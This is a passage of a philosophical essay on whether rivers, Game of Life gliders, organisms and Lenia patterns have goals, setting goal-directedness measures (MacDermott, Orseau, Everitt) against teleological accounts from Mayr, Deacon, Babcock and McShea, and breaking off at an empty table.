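MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict it, and they measure how much it helps. They first choose variables, including a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function then gives a number to each outcome.

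The next step is to predict how something pursuing that utility would behave. It might be good or bad at it, so the method uses a whole family of models, from completely random to perfectly competent. For a single decision, the probability that a model gives to option *d* is

p(d) = exp(β u(d)) / Σ exp(β u(d′))

where *u*(*d*) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all the options. If *β* is 0, every option is equally likely. As *β* increases, the model puts more of its probability on the best option. These are the maximum entropy models, meaning that each is as random as it can be for the level of success it achieves, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond that.

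The score is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting model minus that of random guessing:

score = average of log p(option taken) − log(1/k)

Here *k* is the number of options, and we use the value of *β* that gives the highest score. For a series of decisions, we add up the scores. MacDermott and colleagues call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse that always goes toward it scores log 2, or 1 bit. A mouse that goes toward it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that turns at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative *β* predicts it perfectly. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

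### What water scores

Suppose the land is a grid, and the water at each place can leave in one of four directions and always takes the steepest drop. We treat the direction as the decision and the height lost in that step as the utility. In the limit of infinite *β*, the model gives the steepest direction a probability of 1, so the score is log 1 − log(1/4) = log 4, which is 2 bits, or about 1.39 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses. This is the highest possible score for a decision between four options. If two directions are equally steep, the model gives each a probability of 1/2, and the score for that step falls to 1 bit.

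This result holds only if we score each step as a separate problem. The paper defines the utility of a series of decisions as the sum of the utilities along the way, so the heights lost at each step add up to the total descent. Water that runs from 9 metres to 7 and then into a pit at 4 loses 2 + 3 = 5 metres, the difference between its first and last heights. An agent maximising the total would climb from the pit over the rim at 5 metres and continue to the sea at 0, for a total of 9. Over a whole journey, the goal "lose as much height as you can at each step" therefore has the same utility as "end up as low as possible", and water does not maximise it on land with pits.

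To see how much the pits matter, suppose the water comes to many forks, each with four directions. At every fork, one direction leads to the sea and the other three lead to hollows 5 metres above it. The water takes the steepest direction and then follows the land. The utility is now how low the water ends up, and *q* is the fraction of forks at which the steepest direction is the one that leads to the sea. The best model gives the sea direction a probability of *q* and each of the others (1 − *q*)/3, so the score in bits is

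2 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/3)

| Utility | Land | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost in this step | One steepest direction everywhere | 2 |
| Final height | Steepest direction leads to the sea at 9 forks in 10 | 1.37 |
| Final height | Steepest direction leads to the sea at 3 forks in 4 | 0.79 |
| Final height | Steepest direction leads to the sea at 1 fork in 4 | 0 |
| Final height | All four directions lead to the sea | 0 |

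In the last row, the water reaches the sea whichever way it goes at the fork, so the utility gives no reason to predict one direction over another. An experiment in the paper shows a milder version of this effect. A simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal next to a cliff, and the experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to four. The agent's behaviour was optimal each time, but its score for that goal fell as the goal became easier to reach.

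So water gets its highest score for going downhill. Its score for reaching the sea depends on the land, and can be zero where the sea is easiest to reach. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that saying water "seeks the sea" adds nothing to saying that streams usually end there.

### What the glider scores

We can score a glider in the same way. The decision is which of the four diagonals it travels along, and the utility is how far it moves south-east. On an empty grid, a glider that starts facing south-east always achieves the maximum utility, so it scores 2 bits per four-step cycle. This is as high as the water's score, although the glider only continues in its initial direction.

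The score falls sharply once we include debris. Beer's wedge reverses direction in 59 per cent of the surroundings in which it survives the next step, and keeps its heading in the rest. If we give these surroundings equal weight, the best-fitting model has a slightly negative *β*, because the glider turns back more often than not, and the score is about 0.05 bits. Only the range of conditions differs between the two calculations. MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation that a score describes behaviour in the conditions where we measured it and may change in others.

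The score depends just as much on the choice of variables. If the utility can be any function of the heading and the surroundings, the glider's score goes back up to 2 bits, because some such function will favour whatever the glider does in each case. The paper acknowledges that every deterministic system gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is large enough, and recommends choosing targets that leave the actions out. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes more broadly that whether even a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the frame from which we describe it.

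Scores for different systems are also hard to compare. A stream that takes 100 steps downhill scores 200 bits if we add up the separate steps, while the mouse can score at most 1 bit for its single decision. The authors interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-pursuing model over a random one. A longer run provides more evidence, so the stream's higher score doesn't mean that it is 200 times as goal-directed as the mouse.

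### Agents and devices

A random model is an easy opponent. Water is very far from random, but so is anything else that follows a simple rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, chose a stronger one. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed table, perhaps with some errors. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each explanation is an average over many possible devices or many possible goals. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

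P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react to the last move and the contents of the cell ahead, and the agents could have any one of the balloons as their goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to one. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

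The comparison works well for simple physical cases. If we explained a thrown stone's fall by saying it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Water that always takes the steepest drop also seems borderline, because "move to the lowest neighbouring place" and "want to be lower after this step" make the same predictions and are about equally long. If we take the sea as its goal, water looks much more like a device, because an agent that wanted to reach the sea would avoid the pits.

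The glider gives a less comfortable result. Suppose it starts at the centre of a large empty grid and moves toward the south-east corner, and we adapt the test so that the four moves are the four diagonals and the four possible goals are the corners. After *T* moves, the formulas in the paper give the device explanation a probability of 6/((*T* + 1)(*T* + 2)(*T* + 3)) and the agent explanation at least 1/(4(*T* + 1)). The odds in favour of an agent are therefore at least

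(T + 2)(T + 3) / 24

which is 6.5 to one after 10 moves and about 75 to one after 40. The glider comes out as an agent because the device explanation begins with no opinion about what a device will do in a given situation and has to learn from the data that this one keeps going. The agent explanation already includes the idea of heading steadily for a corner. If we had included "repeat the last move" among the simplest devices, the device explanation would have won. It would also have won if none of the possible goals had been on the glider's path.

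Adding debris need not change the result. Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a small reduction in probability for each switch, because people often change their minds on the way somewhere. A glider that debris had turned back toward the north-west would look like an agent that had changed its mind, provided this didn't happen often. This is the same mistake as choosing the lectern's desires to fit what it does, except for the small reduction in probability.

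Orseau and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they call the probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also consider giving shorter programs more weight, to make the choice of explanations less arbitrary. But a program for a device can include a general method for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the program's length. If we instead penalise programs that take a long time to run, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a further penalty on goals.

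### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a result that they present as a challenge to this approach. For every deterministic system that takes inputs and produces outputs, there is some combination of a goal and beliefs about the world for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal way to pursue that goal.

The proof uses the trick of attributing to the system a belief that it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would make success impossible. On this interpretation, a glider moves south-east because it "believes" that any other move would make it fail. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

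McGregor and colleagues agree that such attributions are rarely useful, and say that their framework does not yet measure which attributions are better than others. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues, who give some goals more weight than others. But it shows that fit alone can't rule out goal-directedness in any deterministic system, including the Game of Life and our model of running water, so only the weighting can.

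### Measures for systems that accept a goal

Several newer measures are for AI systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and tries to extend the approach to more complex environments. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different weakness. A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it is using everything it has. They therefore compare its performance with what it could have achieved:

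goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with its own abilities − random)

A score of 1 means the system fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The researchers gave language models tasks with blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them after taking noisy measurements of their heights. They tested the necessary skills separately to work out what each model could have achieved. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

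This measure is uninformative for a glider. On an empty grid, a glider heading south-east can do only one thing, so its actual performance is also its best possible performance, and the ratio of the two is 1. The ratio is 1 whether the task is to reach the south-east corner or the north-west corner, which the glider is moving away from. The measure only makes sense for a system that can be given a task and could do less than its best at it.

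In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find its way to a marked square in a grid with walls. They then changed the task without making it harder, by rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the starting point with the goal. The model did equally well on the altered grids. Water would pass if we rotated or reflected the whole landscape, since it would still run down to the sea, but it would fail the swap, because water that started at the coast with the spring as its goal would stay at the coast.

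The same experiments suggest that the model's behaviour depended on more than its assigned goal. When the researchers placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went toward the key. Perhaps the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys, or perhaps keys are so often useful in its training data that it moved toward this one out of something like habit. The moves alone don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers went on to examine the model's internal states.

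### Identical scores for different insides

These scores measure how well a chosen goal predicts behaviour, compared with a chosen alternative, over a chosen range of conditions. Once we have made those choices, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that because such choices are needed, goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

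Even if everyone agreed on the choices, a high score would not show that a system has a goal. A small robot could measure the height of the ground on each side, rank the directions according to an instruction in its memory to go lower, and roll down the steepest one. If we set it down next to a stream, on the same slope, it would take the same path as the water. It would score 2 bits for losing height at each step, as the water does, and its score for reaching the sea would match the water's on any land. But the robot, unlike the water, contains an instruction that specifies an outcome and helps to bring it about. If we reversed that instruction, the robot would climb the hill.

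A low score doesn't show that a goal is missing either. If the robot's height sensor broke and gave random readings, the robot would wander about and score close to zero, even though it would still have the instruction to go lower in its memory and would still use it to rank every false reading. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a system's mechanism could have advantages over studying its behaviour, because the mechanism might reveal which variables the system's goals concern and whether those goals would stay the same in new conditions.

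## Whether a river counts: endpoints, programs and external fields

Unlike the water, the robot beside the stream contained an instruction to go lower. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complains that philosophers had ignored this kind of difference. Some called a process teleological if it persists toward an endpoint under varying conditions, and others if its initial properties determine how it ends. Definitions like these cover every inorganic process that comes to an end, so a river would be teleological because it flows into the ocean. Mayr thought it very misleading to put rivers in the same category as organisms that pursue goals.

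Philosophers have used the word *telos* for both goals and mere endpoints. Mayr counts the adult that a fertilised egg develops into as a goal, while the telos of a rainstorm is only the moment when the rain stops. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested calling inorganic processes that tend toward a final state "finious", because "teleological" seemed too strong.

### Endpoints and programs

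Mayr calls a process teleomatic if natural laws alone bring it to an endpoint. Such a process stops when it has used up its potential, like hot iron cooling, or when something blocks it, like a falling stone hitting the ground. Water on the strip of land described earlier stopped at the sea because it had used up its potential, and in the pit because the pit blocked it. It makes no sense to ask what purpose either stop served.

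A process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program. Mayr defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. It is material and exists before the process begins, so a bird's future arrival at a place doesn't have to cause its migration there. Experience can fill in part of a program. A gosling hatches with a program for following a parent, but what it sees after hatching determines which animal it follows.

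An animal with such a program has a goal in the sense defined earlier, because the program specifies an outcome and helps bring it about.

### Stones, uranium and valleys

According to Mayr, the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels argued that because we can predict that a dropped stone will fall, the stone has a program for falling, and that teleomatic and teleonomic processes therefore do not differ. Nagel had argued similarly about radioactive decay.

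Mayr answers that being predictable does not make something a program. Every piece of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. If a stone falls in the mountains and kills someone, Engels would have to say it had a program for killing that person.

The example of the stone that kills someone proves little. Engels could say that the stone had a program for falling and that someone happened to be underneath. Real programs have accidental results too. A migrating bird can die by flying into a window, although it has no program for hitting windows.

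The contrast between general laws and specific programs is more convincing, but a river basin doesn't fit it neatly. All water obeys the same laws, yet every basin has a different shape, and that shape determines which of many possible mouths the water reaches. The land is material, highly specific, and was there before the rain fell. But it seems to lack a blueprint, because no part of a valley specifies the river mouth separately from the ground the water has to cross. The only way to change the destination is therefore to move the ground.

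Mayr therefore has to rely mainly on the blueprint to exclude the river, but he gives little guidance on how to recognise one. Biologists of the time knew too little about the molecular basis of these programs, so they inferred them from the behaviour the programs were supposed to explain. From behaviour alone, it would be hard to deny that a river has a program, but we can deny it because we can also examine the water and the ground.

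A glider fits neither of the two categories well. The initial arrangement of its cells determines which diagonal it follows, much as the valley determines the route of the water. But on an otherwise empty grid it never stops, so there is no endpoint for a program to specify or for natural laws to bring about.

Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, doubts that teleomatic and teleonomic processes can be clearly separated even in organisms. Mayr holds that external forces regulate teleomatic processes, which implies that something internal regulates teleonomic ones. The genes that regulate a bone's growth are inside the animal, but not in any clear sense inside the process of growth. Growth would then be both teleonomic and teleomatic. Hennig also objects to sorting processes by the cause of their goal-directedness. A real heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons, and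 two processes might likewise be goal-directed in the same way for different reasons.

Hennig would prefer to use "teleonomic" for a way of describing things, regardless of what explains them. Almost any description of a process would then count as teleonomic. "The vase is falling over" describes the vase by a state it has not reached yet, lying on the floor, and "the river is flowing to the sea" does the same for the river. If this is right, we can hardly avoid describing rivers by their ends, and these descriptions imply nothing about what is inside them.

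Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, make a distinction like Mayr's but base it on whether a system has a model it can use to work out what would happen if it acted in various ways. A system with such a model can have goals in the full sense, meaning intended future states that may or may not come about. People have such models, but the weather does not, and presumably a river does not either. This requirement is stricter than requiring a program, because an insect might carry out an inherited program without considering any alternatives.

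### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen's restriction of goals to systems far from equilibrium does not mention programs or models. It excludes the marble but does not clearly exclude the river.

Suppose the river in the earlier example carries one cubic metre of water a second down to the sea from a height of 30 metres. The flow converts potential energy into heat at a rate of nearly 300 kilowatts, mostly through turbulence and friction. It continues only because the sun keeps evaporating water from the sea and rain keeps returning it to the hills. So the river is far from equilibrium.

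A river's best-known endpoint, the sea, is an equilibrium, because water that has reached it has no height left to lose, like the marble at the bottom of the bowl. The flow of energy and material does, however, maintain the balanced slope of the riverbed. If the uplift in the example stopped and the rain continued, the lowest kilometre would lose half its slope about every 7,000 years. The balanced slope lasts only while rock keeps rising and water keeps running, so it is an attractor far from equilibrium.

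The restriction therefore rules out reaching the sea, the goal people usually attribute to the river, but permits keeping a certain slope, which hardly anyone would call its goal. Heylighen's account also seems to require some autonomy in the system, which might exclude the slope as well. In that case, the river is excluded because it lacks autonomy, regardless of whether it is far from equilibrium.

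### Running down a difference

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, offer a way to exclude the river despite its constant flow of energy. They call a process terminal if it moves toward the highest or lowest possible value of some quantity. Sugar spreads through tea until the concentration is the same everywhere, and frozen food thaws until it is as warm as the kitchen. Each process stops when the difference in concentration or temperature is gone. Nothing draws the sugar toward an even concentration, and it would not have failed at anything if the process had been interrupted.

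Target-directed processes, by contrast, involve work from a local source that changes what would otherwise happen, and they stop at a value that depends on conditions inside the system. Examples are lifting a book onto a shelf and putting on a coat to lose heat more slowly. Target-directed work can also speed up a terminal process, as when someone clears brush out of a stream and the water reaches the same place sooner.

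Whirlpools and the six-sided cells that form in heated oil are harder to classify because they are orderly and far from equilibrium. Deacon and García-Valdecasas still count them as terminal. Such a flow uses up the difference that drives it. Its form comes from that difference and from the material, rather than from any individual that produces it. Nothing in the flow stores this form, so the flow cannot copy itself.

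Similarly, a river erodes the hills whose height drives its flow, so the slope in the example would decline without uplift.

The balanced slope is harder for them to explain, because the example's 10 metres per kilometre is neither the highest nor the lowest slope possible. The river returns to this value from above and from below, as they expect of a target-directed process. They could reply that rock, rainfall and uplift determine the value from outside. That is largely true, but the slope also depends on the drainage area, and rivers change their own drainage areas by cutting back into the land and capturing one another's headwaters. So the difference between internal and external conditions is at least partly a matter of degree.

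Deacon and García-Valdecasas have a stricter requirement, which a river does not meet. At least two self-organising processes must each supply the conditions that the other needs and keep the other from running down. Water erodes the hills and the hills direct the water, but neither process stops the hills from wearing away.

### Fields that surround what they guide

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock see no need to exclude the river from goal-directed things. In their field theory, larger external structures guide these things. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) describes a field as a physical structure that contains a smaller thing and influences it throughout the area where it moves.

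The standard case is a chemical gradient. Food releases chemicals into the water, so their concentration rises toward the food from every side. The gradient is present wherever a bacterium starts and wherever a current pushes it, which explains both the bacterium's plasticity and its persistence without any influence from the future.

Fields can also be solid. Babcock and McShea give the example of a lake's sloping bank, which directs rain into the lake from wherever on the bank it lands. A river valley does the same over a longer distance, so by their account river water is goal-directed too, though only slightly. In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, Babcock (2023) attributes "the smallest shred of goal directedness" even to a falling rock.

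The theory has more than one measure of how goal-directed a thing is. Babcock proposes that a thing is more goal-directed the further it can depart from its course and still return. A rock falls almost straight down, whereas a ball in a bowl can roll up the side and come back, and a torpedo can recover from much larger deviations. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count levels of organisation instead. The ball moves within one field and has no relevant levels inside it, while a beetle contains many systems that guide smaller parts, such as those controlling its growth and hormones.

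These measures give different results for a river. Its water can start anywhere in a basin of thousands of square kilometres and still reach the mouth, even after a dam has held it back for months, so it should rank well above the ball on the first measure. It ranks about level with the ball on the second, because a drop of water contains no smaller systems that guide its parts.

Babcock's main argument for including such cases is that people exclude them only because they understand them. Before Newton, people naturally supposed that rocks had an inner tendency to go down, and Nagel conceded that a pendulum might have counted as goal-directed then. If someone discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes find food, the microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave exactly as before, so the discovery could not have deprived them of a goal. By the same reasoning,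 knowing how water flows downhill is not enough to show that a river has no goal.

This is a good reply to anyone who excludes the river merely because physical laws explain it, but a weaker one to Mayr, who insists that programs obey physical laws too. A complete theory of how microbes find food might describe their internal program in detail, but rivers have no such program to describe. Babcock notes that Mayr's division has been heavily criticized and that most people have abandoned it, although biologists still use the word "teleonomy".

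### What the field leaves out

In field theory, Babcock and McShea hold that an organism's internal mechanisms are essential but that only the field directs it. For example, the mechanisms that turn a sunflower's head contain no information about where the sun is, so the plant needs sunlight to follow the sun.

A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles are less likely to steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, the beetles became disoriented because they had been using the Milky Way to keep their course. Studying only the beetle's nerves and muscles would not have revealed that it depended on the stars.

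The theory also conflicts with the view that an embryo's genes direct its development. A cell's genes contain no information about where the cell is in the embryo. The cell gets this information from gradients of substances that many cells release together. McShea and Babcock point out that these gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells they guide, so whether a field is external depends on what we say it guides. In experiments by the biologist Michael Levin, flatworms that had lost their heads and tails grew a head at each end after researchers altered the electrical state of their bodies. When researchers cut off both heads, the worms regrew them, although their genes had not changed.

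The claim that only the external field directs movement seems too strong. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. Two turtles from different beaches could meet in the open ocean and then swim off in different directions. The field is the same for both, so the explanation must involve a difference between the turtles, probably what each learned about the field at its own beach. Water from two different springs, by contrast, runs the same way when poured out at the same place.

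Deacon and García-Valdecasas make a related criticism. They accept that all causal tendencies depend on outside influences, but argue that an organism's parts supply these influences to one another, which lets the whole organism counteract its surroundings. A river also shapes the valley that directs it, but its water still runs downhill.

### Useful rivers and hard rocks

Babcock attributes functions as well as goals to non-living things. A chair has the function of supporting a person, but it does not pursue a goal. A common theory defines a trait's function as whatever past selection favoured it for. When waves grind rocks together on a beach, the harder ones last longer, so a kind of selection favours hardness, which suggests that hardness has a function under this theory.

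The philosopher Justin Garson tried to avoid this result by arguing that selection acts only within populations, and that rocks interact too little to form one. Pierrick Bourrat answered with Darwin's example of plants at the edge of a desert, where a drought can kill one plant and spare another even if they never compete. Babcock accepts that rocks have functions to some degree. The same argument would apply to pebbles in a river bed, but at most it gives a function to the hardness of the pebbles and does not give the river a goal.

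A river can also be useful to living things, as when it leaves fertile silt on its banks and plants benefit. *Kant's Critique of Judgement* calls this relative purposiveness, because the river is a means to something else, and distinguishes it from inner purposiveness. The benefit to plants does not show that the river has an end of its own, and it has nothing to do with where the water is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* adds that Kant regarded even the teleology we see in living things as only apparent, a product of our limited cognitive faculties.

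### A straight course without a field

The glider is a hard case for field theory because it seems to head somewhere although no outside gradient steers it. The game's rules apply everywhere on the grid, as a field should, but they favour no direction. Debris can turn the glider, but field theory treats a collision with something of similar size as a source of deviation, not of guidance.

The glider is not a counterexample, however, because the theory is meant to explain persistence and plasticity, and the glider has neither. McShea and Babcock use a thrown ball as an example of something without persistence, because it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind deflects it. A glider likewise travels straight only as long as nothing disturbs it, unlike a dung beetle, which needs the Milky Way to hold its course because rough ground keeps turning it aside.

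The comparison does show that something can look goal-directed without a field. It also produces an odd ranking, in which a falling rock is slightly goal-directed and a glider, with its network of hundreds of processes, is not goal-directed at all. This ranking is reasonable if goal-directedness depends on returning to a course, but harder to accept if internal complexity also matters.

Babcock and McShea argue that mosquitoes act as an external field for caribou in the Arctic, where the insects can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single animal. The herd moves toward places with fewer mosquitoes. We could try to give gliders a similar field by filling a grid with debris that is dense on the left and sparse on the right, then adding many gliders. The gliders on the right would probably last longer, so after a while most of the survivors would be there. They would be the majority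 because the gliders on the left had broken up, not because any glider had turned right to avoid debris. An observer who recorded only where the gliders ended up could not tell the difference, so a test for guidance by a field has to follow individuals.

Applying each account to the two systems gives these verdicts:

| Account | River | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr | Teleomatic, with an endpoint but no program | No program, and no endpoint on an empty grid |
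| Beni and Friston | No goal, because it has no model of what its actions would lead to | No goal, for the same reason |
| Heylighen | No goal of reaching the sea, but perhaps one of keeping its slope | No goal, because its course is not an attractor |
| Deacon and García-Valdecasas | Terminal | Not target-directed, and no difference to run down |
| Babcock and McShea | Slightly goal-directed | Not goal-directed |

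Much of the disagreement about the river is verbal. Babcock agrees with Mayr that a rock's fall is teleomatic, but also calls teleomatic processes goal-directed. Neither thinks that water contains a program. They disagree more substantially about organisms. Mayr thinks a program in the DNA directs an embryo's development, while according to field theory, gradients around the cells direct it. The two-headed flatworms support field theory here, although a gradient can guide only cells that respond to it, and the cells' genes help determine how they respond.

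## Whether a pattern that maintains itself has a goal

Mayr traced an organism's goals to a program, while Babcock and McShea explained goal-directedness by fields that surround and guide an entity. Supporters of the organisational view start from the fact that some things exist only as long as they keep working. A bacterium soon falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing its membrane, whereas a stone persists without doing anything. On this view, the bacterium has a stake in its own continued existence, so it may have a goal even if nothing inside it represents one.

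In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain how a standard of doing well or badly could come from the way parts of a body depend on each other. The liver, lungs and blood vessels need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them. The rest of the body also relies on the heart to pump at a suitable rate, which changes with circumstances. A heart that beats too slowly therefore does badly by a standard that comes from its own body. Nobody has to set the right rate, and no part of the body has to store it.

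Whether something has a goal, on the organisational view, depends on how its body works now. The evolutionary sense of "goal" depends on what natural selection favoured in the past, so it does not apply to gliders. The organisational view might apply to them, because a glider that has just formed from random debris has the same organisation as any other.

### Blocks, gliders and precariousness

Autopoiesis, the self-production that Beer looked for in the glider, is the best-known version of the idea. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the glider meets both conditions for autopoiesis (a closed network and a self-made boundary), but that so do the block and the blinker (a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical).

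The block is a reason to doubt that these conditions are enough for a goal. Each of its four live cells has the other three as neighbours, so each stays live and helps keep the others live. A block can even repair itself. If we delete one cell, the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours and becomes live again in the next step.

```
block    one cell removed    next step
....     ....                ....
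.##.     .##.                .##.
.##.     .#..                .##.
....     ....                ....
```

The glider in the earlier example turned into a beehive after losing a cell. The block keeps its form better, yet hardly anyone would say that its goal is to stay square.

Di Paolo and Thompson argued in 2014 that an autonomous system must be precarious as well as closed, according to *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023). A system is precarious if its processes exist only because it keeps producing and maintaining them. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a glider. In their view, each kind depends on which of a system's features are part of its definition and which emerge, because emergent features fall apart without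 ongoing maintenance.

The definition of the Game of Life supplies the grid and the rules. Nothing that happens on the grid can damage them, and updates use no resources. Whether there is a glider depends on how the live cells are arranged. If we scattered a glider's five live cells far apart, they would all die in one step, because none would have a live neighbour. If we arranged them as a glider on an otherwise empty grid, the pattern would continue forever.

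Beer and colleagues argue that only a system of this kind can have limits of survival that come from the system itself. In many models of simple cells, the experimenter counts the cell as dead when the concentration of some chemical falls below a chosen level. The glider stops existing when its network breaks down, so the experimenter only has to decide how to treat brief disruptions.

This sort of precariousness does not exclude the block, though, because its four cells would also die if we scattered them. A defender of the view could point out that a glider replaces all its live cells as it moves, as organisms replace their materials, while an undisturbed block keeps the same four forever. The defender could instead require a flow of energy. Barandiaran and Rama describe organisms as systems that use energy to build the structures that keep them far from equilibrium. But this requirement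 would exclude both the block and the glider, since the Game of Life has nothing that corresponds to energy.

### Why the glider fits better than the river

Deacon and García-Valdecasas illustrate what physical mutual maintenance might look like with a hypothetical particle called an autogen, which resembles a simple virus but needs no host cell. It combines two chemical processes, each of which would stop if it ran alone. In the first, molecules of types A and B help to make each other until the raw materials run low or the molecules drift apart. In the second, protein-like molecules assemble into a closed shell until too few remain in the surrounding liquid.

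If the reaction between A and B also produces shell molecules as a by-product, shells will tend to form where the reaction is fastest, and some will close around A and B. This stops the reaction before it has used up the raw materials and keeps A and B together. If something later breaks the shell open where there are raw materials, the reaction starts again and makes more shell molecules until a new shell closes. The contents may spread out enough to form two autogens, in which case the particle has reproduced.

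Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the closed particle a target state because it preserves both processes' capacity to restart. They consider it the simplest case of real teleology. The autogen's parts rebuild a closed shell even though the autogen contains no separate description of one.

A river also has processes that reinforce each other. Water cuts a channel, and the deeper channel gathers more water. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to this, since it grows stronger each time a person acts on it. They don't think a single habit amounts to an agent, and they also compare it to a parasite. Only a large web of habits that depend on one another has an identity to preserve.

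A river's channel depends on its flow much more than the flow depends on the channel. The Shoshone's old channel through the Pryor Mountains filled with debris once the river had lost its headwaters. But if a landslide fills a channel, rain still falls in the hills and the water takes another route down. It is also hard to say when a river has stopped existing, because a river that dries up every summer or moves to a new bed may still count as the same river.

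A glider has a closed network, a boundary and a fairly definite end, so it fits the organisational view better than a river does. This reverses the ranking in field theory, where the river was slightly goal-directed and the glider was not. The glider still falls well short of the autogen because, although it continues itself, it has no tendency to re-form once broken.

### Moving patterns in Lenia

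Some moving patterns do restore themselves. Gaul, one of Beer's co-authors, has extended the glider analysis to grid worlds with larger neighbourhoods and to one in continuous space. Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, also replaces the Game of Life's two cell states with a continuous range.

Each cell in Lenia has a value from 0 to 1. At every step, the program calculates a weighted average of the values around the cell, *U*, in which the weights depend only on distance. A growth function *G* then determines whether the cell's value rises or falls:

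new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

The program replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. If a cell has the value 0.5, the step size Δ*t* is 0.1 and *G*(*U*) is −0.4, the new value is 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46. In the usual versions, *G* is positive only when *U* is within a certain range, much as a cell in the Game of Life is live at the next step only if it has neither too few live neighbours nor too many.

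With suitable settings, some starting patterns settle into a compact shape that travels across the grid. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Jesse Cool, Benedikt Hartl, Michael Levin and Samantha Petti tested how four of these patterns respond to regions that give them no information. "Agnosiophobia" is an invented word meaning fear of the unknown.

The researchers could not simply set the cells in a region to 0, because a zero is information too. Instead they left the hidden cells out of the average:

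U = (weighted sum of the visible values) / (total weight of the visible cells)

Hiding a region in this way withholds information, but it also physically disturbs the pattern and can destroy it. For a cell at the front edge of a pattern, half the weight in its neighbourhood might fall on the pattern's body, where the average value is 0.3, and half on the empty space ahead. Then *U* is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. If the empty half is hidden, *U* becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30. The cell now grows or shrinks at a different rate, although the space ahead is as empty as before.

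### What the four patterns did

The four patterns (O2u, K4s, K6s and S1s for short) came from Chan's catalogue. Cool and colleagues placed each one at the centre of ten environments, which differed in the size, shape and spacing of their hidden regions. In each environment, they ran the pattern for 2,000 steps in each of 360 starting directions, for a total of 14,400 runs (4 × 10 × 360).

The researchers needed a way to tell whether a pattern was still intact after it had moved and turned. Their method lists a pattern's cell values from highest to lowest and compares the list with a typical one for the same pattern. A pattern counts as recovered if the average difference over five steps is within the range seen in undisturbed patterns, and as dead if its values add up to less than 0.01. The list ignores where the cells are, so a scrambled pattern with the right values would pass as intact.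 However, they report that the method reliably separates intact patterns from the other outcomes they saw.

O2u, K4s and K6s tended to turn away from hidden regions or travel along their edges. S1s usually died when it met one. No part of any pattern was specifically for avoiding these regions, and nobody had designed or selected the patterns to avoid them.

To find out why they differed, the researchers placed a hidden three-by-three-cell square on each active cell of each pattern in turn and left it there.

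| Pattern | Behaviour near hidden regions | Where a small hidden square killed it |
|---|---|---|
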